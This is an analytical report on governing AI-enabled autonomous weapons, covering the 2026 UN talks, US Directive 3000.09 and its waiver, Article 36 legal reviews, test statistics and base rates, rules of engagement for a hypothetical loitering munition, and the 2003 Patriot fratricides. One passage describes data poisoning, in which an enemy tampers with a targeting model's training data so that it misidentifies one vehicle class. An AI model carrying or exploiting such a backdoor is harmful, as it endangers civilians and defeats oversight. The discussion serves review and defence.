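The prohibitions mostly restated existing law, so the regulations would have changed practice more. An army could still have used the loitering munition, but would have been expected to justify the size of the munition's search area and the number of launchers it could attack. But "should" is weaker than "must", and several states at the last session resisted anything that looked like a compulsory list. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC replied that all of them were necessary, although their details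 would vary, and pointed out that the draft set no precise limits on area or time.

States adopted a final report by consensus on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) explains that the report kept a description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law and the principle that compliance requires human control and judgement. The group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability under pressure from states including Russia and the United States. Those deletions matter to designers because a commander can limit a munition's search area, but only the people who build and test it can make its target recognition predictable.

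The draft's phrase "human judgement and control" also became "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might suggest continuous human control. Pakistan disliked it because "control" without "human" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Another UN transcript, from shortly before adoption, records Türkiye's understanding that the new phrase creates no new legal standard. A state with that understanding could accept the report without changing how it uses its weapons.

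The chair was clearer about which weapons the text covers. He recorded the group's understanding that the description depends on what a system can do rather than what engineers designed it for. Like the American directive, the text counts a system as autonomous if people name only a class of target and the system chooses targets within that class.

Support for a treaty grew while the text became weaker. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations by September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal talks on a binding instrument before the convention's Review Conference in November. The United States,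 Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and under the convention's consensus rule one objection can block a proposal.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but it does not commit any state to accept legal limits in 2028.

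The opponents include major military powers, though some states at war disagree with them. Ukraine supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's news report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as happened with landmines, but it would not bind the powers that didn't join. For now, a commander's obligations come from existing law and national policy.

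### The American standard under revision

American policy could change sooner than the international rules. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, set a deadline for revising the directive. The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is departmental policy, so the department can strengthen, weaken or replace it without a vote in Congress. Contractors designing a weapon that will take years to build therefore cannot count on the 2023 wording to last.

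Congress could make the standard more durable through the annual defence bill. The House version would require the directive to be updated, but the update could weaken human control, for example by removing the word "judgment". If Congress put the existing phrase into law, a future secretary could not delete it but could still decide what level of judgement was appropriate. To settle that, a bill would have to specify who makes the judgement, whether that person may make it before launch, and whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon afterwards.

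## Legal review, testing and approval before use

Before a weapon enters service, officials have to find out whether it can comply with the law and meet whichever standard of human control the state has adopted. They usually work in six steps: staff define the intended use, lawyers review the weapon, testers measure its behaviour, senior officials approve it, the service fields it with stated limits, and all of them reassess it when something important changes. The legal review overlaps with the testing, because lawyers have to tell testers early what to measure and cannot finish the review until they have the results.

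The first step needs more care for a trained model than for a rifle, since a model's accuracy depends on what its camera sees. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, applied an Australian method for ethical AI to an imagined command system that would let one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles. The method's checklist starts with the military context and the decisions that the AI supports, and ends with verification, the sixth step. For the loitering munition, a useful definition might be "finds truck-mounted rocket launchers by day, in open country with light civilian traffic, for up to 40 minutes, under jamming". Testers can reproduce each of these conditions, whereas "finds enemy vehicles" would leave them to guess which conditions to test.

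Each office that takes over the weapon then has to receive the definition and its limits. The Australian Department of Defence requires each Accountable Officer to tell the next one about the system's risks, limitations and controls before handing over responsibility, and to document the transfer.

### What a lawyer asks about a learned system

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under Australian policy, a system may need review at more than one of these stages. The American directive on autonomous weapons also requires a legal review before a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

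Reviewers have traditionally asked whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes superfluous injury, and whether it is indiscriminate. AI changes little about the first two questions, since no treaty bans loitering munitions as such and the warhead causes the injuries. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. For an artillery shell, a reviewer can look at how far shells land from the aiming point. A loitering munition's AI model does part of the aiming, so the reviewer also needs to know how often it mistakes a farm truck for a launcher. Test reports that engineers wrote to improve the product therefore become evidence about whether the army may lawfully use it.

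The reviewer would need answers to several further questions:

- Which vehicles, seasons and regions did the training data leave out?
- How often does the model misidentify each kind of civilian vehicle, in each environment where the army intends to use it?
- What does the munition do when its model is uncertain or its link fails?
- What can the operator see, and how can the operator stop an attack?
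- Did the testers use the same version that the troops will receive?

A lawyer cannot answer these questions by inspecting the munition and has to rely on engineers' records. The Department of Defense requires designers to use technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do. If the records are poor, a cautious reviewer can restrict the weapon to the conditions the tests covered, or refuse to approve it.

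### How much a clean test record proves

Even if the munition never attacks the wrong target in 300 test runs among launchers and farm vehicles, its true failure rate could be above zero, because a weapon that rarely fails will often get through 300 runs by luck.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% for 300 trials gives a *p* of about 1%. A weapon with a failure rate above 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

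The bound is the highest failure rate that the trials cannot rule out, and the actual rate may be much lower. Even after 300 trials without a failure, if an army launches 1,000 of these munitions, about ten could attack the wrong target. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers made only ten flights over the same valley and counted 30 passes on each, the passes on a flight would share the same light, weather and vehicles. In the worst case, all the passes on a flight would succeed or fail together, so the testers would have only ten independent trials and the upper bound would be about 26%.

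Similarly, if engineers retrain the model after every failure and repeat the same 300 trials until it passes, the result shows that the model can handle those trials, but not how it would perform on new ones. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping some trials secret from the developers and using them only for the final assessment.

### When most alarms are false

A model can perform very well in a test and still be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags as military. Suppose a model correctly flags 98% of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 98% of civilian vehicles (its specificity). If it sees 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, it would flag 98 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones.

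| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

Only 98 of the 296 flagged vehicles are military, or about one in three. The model makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of vehicle, but there are 99 times as many civilian ones. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, 98% of the same model's flags would be correct.

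An army might want at least 95% of the model's flags in the first setting to be correct. With 98 correct flags, the model could then wrongly flag only about five of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, an error rate of roughly 0.05%. By the calculation for clean records, the model would have to classify nearly 6,000 civilian vehicles in testing without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than that.

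A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. If another sensor with the same accuracy examined the 296 flagged vehicles, it would flag about 96 military vehicles and four civilian ones, so 96% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a truck carrying long pipes under a tarpaulin may look like a launcher to both sensors, in which case the second check adds much less.

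The consequences also depend on how the army uses the flags. If the model only makes recommendations, staff have 296 flagged vehicles to examine before anyone attacks. If it steers a munition that needs no approval, the munition could strike any of the 198 that are civilian.

### From the test range to the battlefield

Both calculations are useful only if the trials resemble the battlefield. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would perform poorly on images of Germany or Russia because the landscapes differ. Project Maven had a similar problem when its users moved from Afghanistan to Ukraine.

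An average can hide this difference. Suppose the munition misidentifies 0.5% of civilian vehicles in desert and 10% in farmland, and 90% of the test takes place in desert. The overall error rate is 1.45%, which looks tolerable. If the army then fights in an area where 80% of the vehicles are in farmland, the rate rises to 8.1%, although the model has not become worse in either environment. Reviewers therefore need separate results for each environment and the number of trials used for each, because a low error rate in farmland may be based on only twenty trucks.

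The enemy causes some of the differences between testing and combat. The American directive calls for testing against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, such as decoys and jamming. Data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training data, is harder to test for. It could cause a model to misidentify one class of vehicle while handling the others normally. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that neither the operator nor the system could detect this in real time, because the system would be working as it was trained to. Testers might catch it beforehand, but only if their tests happened to include the affected class, so records of the data's origin matter as well as test scores.

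The army could narrow the gap with a final trial in the area of operations. It would fly the munition's camera and model over the actual valley without a warhead, and analysts would compare each identification with other intelligence. The trial would show how the model classifies local trucks and how much civilian traffic there is, but not how the enemy will behave after the first attack.

### Who decides how many errors are acceptable

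Better testing can reduce uncertainty about an error rate but cannot show that the rate is lawful, because the law of armed conflict sets no permitted percentage of mistaken attacks. Whether an attack meets the duties of precaution and proportionality depends on what else the force could have used, who was nearby and what the commander wanted to achieve.

The choice of measure affects how accurate a model appears. A model can be 98% accurate overall and still be wrong about two in three of the vehicles it flags. An official who has seen only the first figure might approve a search they would have refused had they seen the second.

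Engineers can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. If they require stronger evidence for flagging a vehicle, the model might wrongly flag 20 civilian vehicles instead of 198 but miss 30 launchers instead of two. Those launchers could fire on soldiers or on a town. Somebody has to decide how much risk civilians near the target should bear and how much the force should accept, because accuracy data cannot determine this.

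Comparing the munition with existing methods is more helpful. If a pilot would misidentify more vehicles than the munition in the same conditions, that is a reason to prefer the munition, since the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. But making fewer errors than the pilot does not make the attack lawful, because the army could also wait, gather more intelligence or call off the attack.

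The American directive does not set a number either. It aims to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets mission objectives, and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. It does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. That official, or the equivalent in other countries, should set the threshold for a particular weapon and use before testing begins. Otherwise, programme managers who have already spent their budget will be tempted to call whatever result they obtained acceptable.

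Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, who could imagine AI determining which targets to hit. He said that people would have to be confident it would deliver violence only where they intended. Test data can justify some of that confidence, but no finite number of trials can establish that a system will never deliver violence anywhere else.

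### Whether decision-support software needs a review

Lawyers agree that Article 36 covers the loitering munition, but disagree about whether it covers a program that ranks vehicles for a commander to consider. The Cove credits the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland with advancing the debate, Copeland through work on AI as a method of warfare.

The case against reviewing software that recommends targets is that the software does not itself injure anyone, and the commander must verify the target whatever it recommends. Reviewing every tool that informs an attack would also leave the small number of qualified lawyers less time to review weapons such as missiles.

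Supporters of review can point to the protocol's wording, which covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. A force that used to build target files by hand and now attacks from a ranked list has arguably adopted a new method. The list may also contain far more errors than its users realise, as the base-rate calculation shows. The protocol does not define "method of warfare", so its text does not settle the dispute.

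Allied IMPACT, the research system that Gaetjens and colleagues used as their model, shows how unclear the boundary can be. Its developers built it as decision support. In a 2018 exercise, it allowed one operator to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, though this does not show that one person could judge 17 possible targets. One of its modules takes the operator through nine required steps, based on the law of armed conflict, to engage a target and release a weapon. The module fires nothing by itself, but a badly designed step could lead an operator to release a weapon unlawfully, so a weapons reviewer would have good reason to examine those steps.

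Gaetjens and colleagues also suggest that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not help a decision-maker most, and that a less efficient one closer to normal human decision-making may sometimes be more appropriate. A review of a decision-support tool should therefore cover both the program and the procedure for using it. A ranking tool might be acceptable if an analyst checks the evidence behind every name, but not if an officer approves a page of names at once.

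The dispute has practical consequences. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes the Pentagon's June 2026 announcement that it would field AI tools for decision support and targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer promised to keep human judgement central to every targeting decision. But under the revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April, AI in future systems could initiate actions while people monitor them. If a tool began initiating actions, a lawyer's earlier conclusion that it only advised a commander would no longer hold.

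Even without Article 36, the duty to take precautions gives commanders a reason to want test results, since they cannot sensibly rely on a tool of unknown accuracy. In a formal review, a lawyer also examines the tool before its first use and can set conditions on how it is used. The best candidates for formal review are tools that identify or rank possible targets or estimate civilian harm.

### The American senior review and its waiver

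Under Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons outside the exempt groups need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, so an army cannot avoid the second approval by calling the weapon a prototype.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
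| Human judgement | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need | Demonstrations show that displays, training and doctrine allow them to exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises failures and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in data, environment and use |
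| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive's testing rules apply more widely, to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when a system's parts interact, and check the system's resistance to cyber attack. If the system uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

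In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The provision does not define urgent need, set an expiry date or require a review afterwards. On a plain reading, it covers only the senior approvals and the checks attached to them, since the testing rules and the services' duty to obtain legal reviews appear elsewhere in the directive. A munition granted a waiver would therefore still need tests and a legal review, but no senior official would have to confirm that they were good enough.

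Human Rights Watch criticised the department for keeping waivers when it reissued the directive in 2023. It is unclear how much the waiver has mattered. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the characteristics that trigger the review or any that did had received a waiver. Either way, there was no public record of the review stopping or changing a weapon in its first seven years. This leaves little evidence that the review works, though the prospect of one may have discouraged some proposals.

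Much of the evidence for the second approval should come from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to independently assess whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office is to oversee test standards for autonomous weapons, approve the operational test plans of major programmes and set standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous government staff. He argued in his memo that some of the office's work was redundant or non-essential.

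The cuts left the duties in the directive unchanged but gave each remaining tester more systems to cover. AI adds to that work because every significant update may require another review. The cuts do not prove that any particular weapon received a worse test. A cheap loitering munition may not count as a major programme, in which case the service that wants it also plans and judges its tests, unless the office chooses to oversee it.

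### Faster approvals for unmanned systems and counter-drone weapons

In 2026, the Pentagon also reorganised its management of unmanned systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. On 30 September, he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Neither change alters who must approve an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive, but they could affect those approvals because a single manager and a dedicated command can press for speed more effectively than scattered programme offices.

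Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September makes the clearest change to approvals. It says legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewer has the necessary information, ExecutiveGov reports. Approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and must use another organisation's existing clearances and test results to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an authority has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

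The memo shortens the ordinary legal and safety reviews for counter-drone weapons, whether or not they use AI. This matters for AI because many defensive systems are exempt from senior review, so the ordinary reviews are among the main checks left on them.

There are good reasons for haste. A base that waits months for permission to use a tested jammer remains exposed to drones. Ten days may also be enough if the lawyer receives a complete file with separate results for each environment. The reviewer's main protection is that the ten days begin only when the necessary information arrives, so the reviewer can insist on proper test data first. Insisting will be harder when the requester is in a hurry.

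Sharing test results carries more risk because two bases may face the same drone in very different surroundings. A gun that performed well over an empty desert range may be dangerous beside an airport, where a trained model also has to recognise light aircraft. The memo's limit on repeated safety reviews is more carefully drawn, since it stops applying when a material change brings new risk. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the limit also depends on the system's configuration staying the same. A retrained model should count as a new configuration, and a move to the airport as a new use. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise breaches of the law.

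Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the corrected guidance of 5 November requires organisations to forward completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The earlier version had instead named a deputy general counsel for the new portfolio managers, who would also have helped coordinate a fielding review. The task force coordinates counter-drone purchases, so its adviser works for an organisation with an interest in fielding weapons quickly. The general counsel still receives the reviews, which limits the problem.

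The memo also directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Delay can lead to deaths, so a record of it is useful. The department could keep an equally visible record of what happens after approvals, such as a system approved in haste nearly shooting down a friendly aircraft.

### Which changes should lead to another review

Approval applies to the version of the system that officials examined. If a munition has passed 3,000 trials and engineers then retrain its model, those results apply to the old version. Repeating every trial after each update would be slow and expensive, but assuming that the new version is at least as good would defeat the purpose of testing.

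The American directive deals with this partly through operating states, which describe what a system is doing at a given moment, such as searching, tracking, attacking or returning to its search. Testers must examine any new or revised state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, for example by letting the munition go straight from searching to attacking, the whole system may need a new operational test. This works well for changes that engineers can see in the design, but retraining can change which trucks the munition attacks without changing any state or transition.

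A modified weapon needs a new senior review if it differs "substantially" from what officials approved, but the directive does not define that word. The directive also asks for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, and for new approval when their algorithms change substantially. In a war where the enemy repaints its vehicles every week, there will not always be time to both reprogram a weapon and approve it again.

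Reviewers could handle much of this by approving a range of changes in advance. They might allow engineers to add new images of launchers to the training data, provided the new version passes a fixed set of secret trials and makes no more errors on any type of civilian vehicle than the old one. Such an update would need a tester's signature and a note to the lawyer. Engineers would have to return to the reviewers if they wanted the munition to recognise a new class of target, attack on weaker evidence, or operate in a kind of terrain the trials did not cover. Replacing the whole model should normally lead to a full review, because evidence about one model is of little use in judging another.

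A review may also be necessary when the software has not changed. If farmers start using former army trucks, or the enemy mounts launchers on buses, the munition's error rate changes. The share of military vehicles in the area can also fall after a successful week, and then a larger share of the munition's flags will be wrong. The Cove proposes that a change to the model should trigger a review, which would miss these cases. Someone with authority to suspend the weapon therefore has to monitor its results in the field.

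If every update counted as a new weapon, units might postpone a correction that would protect civilians because they did not want to lose the weapon for a month. When an update fixes a known fault, staff could restrict or withdraw the old version at once and give the new one limited approval while testing continues. All of this requires the army to know when the model changes, which depends on its arrangements with the supplier.

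### Certification before a contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes moving some of these checks earlier, by having Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document that lists the training data and known gaps in that data, the conditions in which testers have validated the model, its known failures, and the uses for which the system is not certified.

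The main argument for early review is that by the time a weapon reaches the troops, its makers have chosen the data and the design. If the training data lacks farm trucks, training an operator cannot add them. The Pentagon also has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The list of excluded uses would be especially valuable because it would give lawyers, planners and Congress the same account of where a system should not be used.

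The proposal suits finished products, such as a ranking tool that a company already sells, but works poorly for a weapon to be developed under the contract. When the army orders a new loitering munition, there may be no trained model to certify. The first senior review under Directive 3000.09 deals with this by examining the design and test plans, leaving the test results for the second review. A strict rule of certification before any contract would also favour large companies that can afford to build a system without a customer. Smaller companies might lack the money to do this, or access to the military images needed for a fair test.

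Certification in stages would avoid most of these difficulties. Before winning the contract, the supplier would provide whatever evidence existed, a list of the gaps in it and a test plan. Further payments and permission to field the weapon would depend on the test results. Government testers would need to run the decisive trials themselves, since the supplier has an interest in a good card. But the Pentagon's test office is short of staff, and a certification law would not fix that unless Congress also paid for testers.

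The proposal also does not set a required error rate, so officials would still have to choose one, and a lawyer would have to decide whether the intended use was lawful. A certificate could make that legal decision harder if busy officials took it as proof that the weapon was safe everywhere. A good card would therefore state the model's version, the number of independent trials in each environment, the errors for each type of civilian vehicle and the proportion of military vehicles in the test, rather than a single accuracy score. An officer considering the munition for a farming valley could then see that testers had tried it on twelve kinds of truck, all in the desert, and ask for a trial over the valley first.

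## Limits set in rules of engagement and orders

A legal review establishes where and how a force could lawfully use a weapon. A commander also has to know how much of that permission applies in a particular operation. Reviewers might approve the loitering munition for any open country with light civilian traffic. A government could let troops use it in all such places in one campaign, but forbid its use within ten kilometres of a border in another, because a stray attack might bring a neighbouring state into the war. A weapons reviewer would have had no reason to impose that limit, which is unrelated to the munition's accuracy.

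### From rules of engagement to a single launch

Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, describes rules of engagement as a mix of military and political requirements within the bounds of the law. They may be issued as execution orders, operational plans or standing directives, and military legal advisers usually draft them. Many soldiers never see the full rules and carry a card with a simplified version. Targeting directives further restrict which objects a force may attack and give instructions for limiting collateral damage. Tactical directives govern one type of mission or weapon, such as all loitering munitions in the force.

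Vestner suggests that rules of engagement for an AI system could set a zone, a list of tasks, time checks, and the targets it may or may not engage. They could also vary the system's autonomy between phases of an operation, require it to flag unexpected events, and require a commander to refer some decisions to a superior. Staff can program many of these limits directly, but not all. For example, rules of engagement often let troops fire on someone who shows hostile intent, which a soldier judges from behaviour and circumstances. A programmer would have to replace "hostile intent" with something a camera can detect, such as a raised launcher tube, and a lawyer would have to agree that the substitute is at least as strict.

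Vestner expects formal orders to become irrelevant for controlling AI, because people will set parameters instead. This is true of the machine, but people still need an order to show who authorised the launch and on what terms. The parameters can also differ from the order. If the commander restricts the search to the east bank of a river but the operator loads last week's boundary, the munition will search last week's area. Somebody should therefore check the loaded settings against the signed order before launch.

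A no-strike list contains places that the force may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Before an ordinary air strike, staff check the aim point against the list. A munition that searches for its target has no aim point at launch, so staff would have to load every listed site in the area as an excluded zone, with a margin for the blast. If a clinic opened in a farmhouse after the zones were loaded, the munition would have no record of it unless staff updated them. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, several targeting experts hope that software could check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might catch a school that the military's own files had missed, but not a clinic that nobody has mapped. Besides the humanitarian harm, carelessness in developing targets can, in extreme cases,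 damage the United States and its allies strategically, according to a Pentagon manual quoted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016).

Staff normally make a collateral damage estimate for a particular weapon at a particular point. For the munition, they would have to make one for each part of the search area and exclude the parts where the expected harm was too high. Each estimate would hold only for certain hours, because a field that is empty at dawn may be full of workers by nine.

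The estimate of civilian harm often determines who may approve the attack. Suppose a brigade commander may approve only strikes that staff expect to harm no civilians, and a general must approve the rest. Staff divide the munition's search area into 100 squares and expect no civilian deaths from a strike in 95 of them, but two deaths from a strike in any of the other five. The munition could attack in one of those five squares, so either staff should exclude them or the general should decide, even though the average of 0.1 deaths might look low enough for the brigade commander to approve the strike.

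### An order for the loitering munition

Suppose an enemy launcher has been firing from a 20-square-kilometre valley, in conditions the reviewers' approval covers. A brigade commander might issue the following order.

| Limit | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Truck-mounted rocket launchers with raised tubes; no other vehicles and no people | The rules of engagement permit nothing else |
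| Area | The marked 20 square kilometres, except within 300 metres of a building or a site on the no-strike list | The targeting directive and the collateral damage estimate |
| Duration | 40 minutes, starting no later than 10:00 | Staff observed the traffic that morning, and it may change |
| Engagements | One munition and one attack; a further launch needs a new order | Staff must assess the first attack before another |
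| Aborting | Break off if a person or another vehicle enters the blast area, if the target enters an excluded zone, or if the operator cancels | The facts behind the approval no longer hold |
| Lost communications | Break off any attack and stop searching; after 60 seconds without a link, fly to marked empty ground and disarm | Nobody could cancel the attack |
| Authority | The brigade commander approves the launch; only the division may enlarge the area, extend the time or add target types | Troops under pressure should not widen their own permission |

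The conditions for aborting work only while the munition can still turn away. It may be unable to do so in the last seconds of its dive, and the commander needs to know how many seconds that is. If it is five, a child on a bicycle can travel 25 metres after the last chance to abort the strike.

Under this order, an enemy with a jammer can make the munition abandon its search. The commander could instead let it complete an attack on a launcher that the operator confirmed before the link failed. That would preserve some of its usefulness, but the operator could no longer cancel the attack if somebody walked up to the launcher. Letting the munition keep searching by itself would leave only the other limits to constrain it. That might be reasonable over an empty desert but reckless in a valley with farms.

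The limit on engagements matters most when a unit launches several munitions at once. If six munitions search for one launcher, five of them may find something else. Launching more munitions also requires more people to supervise them. Boulanin and colleagues report a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. If each munition's camera counts as one payload, one munition needs three people and six need 13. A unit with five trained people could supervise two. The formula is a rule of thumb, not a legal standard, but an order that relies on supervision should at least name the people who will do it.

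### What a smaller search area changes

Suppose that 200 civilian vehicles would pass the munition's sensor during the full search, and that the model misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles as launchers. The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.01, or two. If the commander allows only a quarter of the area and half the time, and traffic is uniform across both, only an eighth as many vehicles, or 25, would pass the sensor. The expected number of errors would then fall to 0.25.

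If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error falls from 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87%, to 1 − 0.99²⁵, about 22%. A 22% chance of misidentifying a civilian vehicle is still dangerous unless something else prevents the attack. Two expected errors mean that the munition will probably misidentify at least one civilian vehicle during a full search. It can attack only once, but it may attack that vehicle unless it finds a real launcher first or an abort condition applies.

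Traffic is rarely spread evenly across an area or over time. If the valley's only road crosses the chosen quarter and carries 160 of the 200 vehicles, operating for half the time would expose 80 of them, and the expected number of errors would be 0.8. The half-hour before a market opens may be busier than the rest of the morning. Errors can also cluster. If the model always mistakes one farmer's water tanker for a launcher, the risk depends mainly on whether the farmer drives it that day.

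If the launcher could be anywhere in the valley, searching a quarter of it also gives at most a quarter of the original chance of finding the launcher. The brigade might then order eight short flights to cover the same ground for the same time. Together they would scan 200 vehicles, with two expected errors, as before. Tighter limits reduce the total risk only if intelligence suggests where the launcher is, or if the commander accepts that the munition may not find it.

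The calculation counts vehicles, not people, so a full bus and an empty truck each count as one error. It omits bystanders whom a correct attack on a launcher would kill, and enemy responses such as parking launchers beside farms. It also does not show that 0.25 expected errors is acceptable, since the law sets no such figure. It is most useful for comparing options. If staff find that traffic drops by 90% after dark, and the model works as well at night, waiting until dark would cut the expected errors to 0.2, slightly below the smaller search's 0.25, while still covering the whole valley.

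### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would tolerate great risks, whereas Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. The Army reversed this guidance after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite Hawley's warnings the following year.

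On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how several safeguards failed together:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
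- The aircraft's identification transponder did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode that coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
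- The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The British inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because it lacked its own links to headquarters, not because the machine fired by itself. In launching the missile, the crew complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command also found that the crew had followed the rules, but attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board's broader explanation is more useful to anyone writing orders, because the board considered the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

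An article in The Cove on the Tornado's loss points out that the battery was cut off from the wider air picture but remained at "weapons tight", a status that allows a crew to fire at anything they identify as hostile. The article recommends stricter control for isolated batteries. That would help in many cases, but even the strictest status, "weapons hold", normally lets crews defend themselves, which is what this crew believed they were doing. The self-defence rule needed its own condition, such as confirmation from another sensor when the battery is isolated. Such a condition would delay the response to a real missile by seconds.

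The Army's precaution of keeping launchers on standby failed on 2 April, when Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track, which led to the tactical director's "ready" order and the unintended launch. The interceptor's own seeker then searched for a ballistic missile and found the jet.

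Central Command's account differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the command centre ordered the launch. Their matching reports made everyone more confident, but agreement between operators is weak evidence if the same fault or assumption misled them all. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says, without giving details, that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. The public record does not settle whether the director meant to fire.

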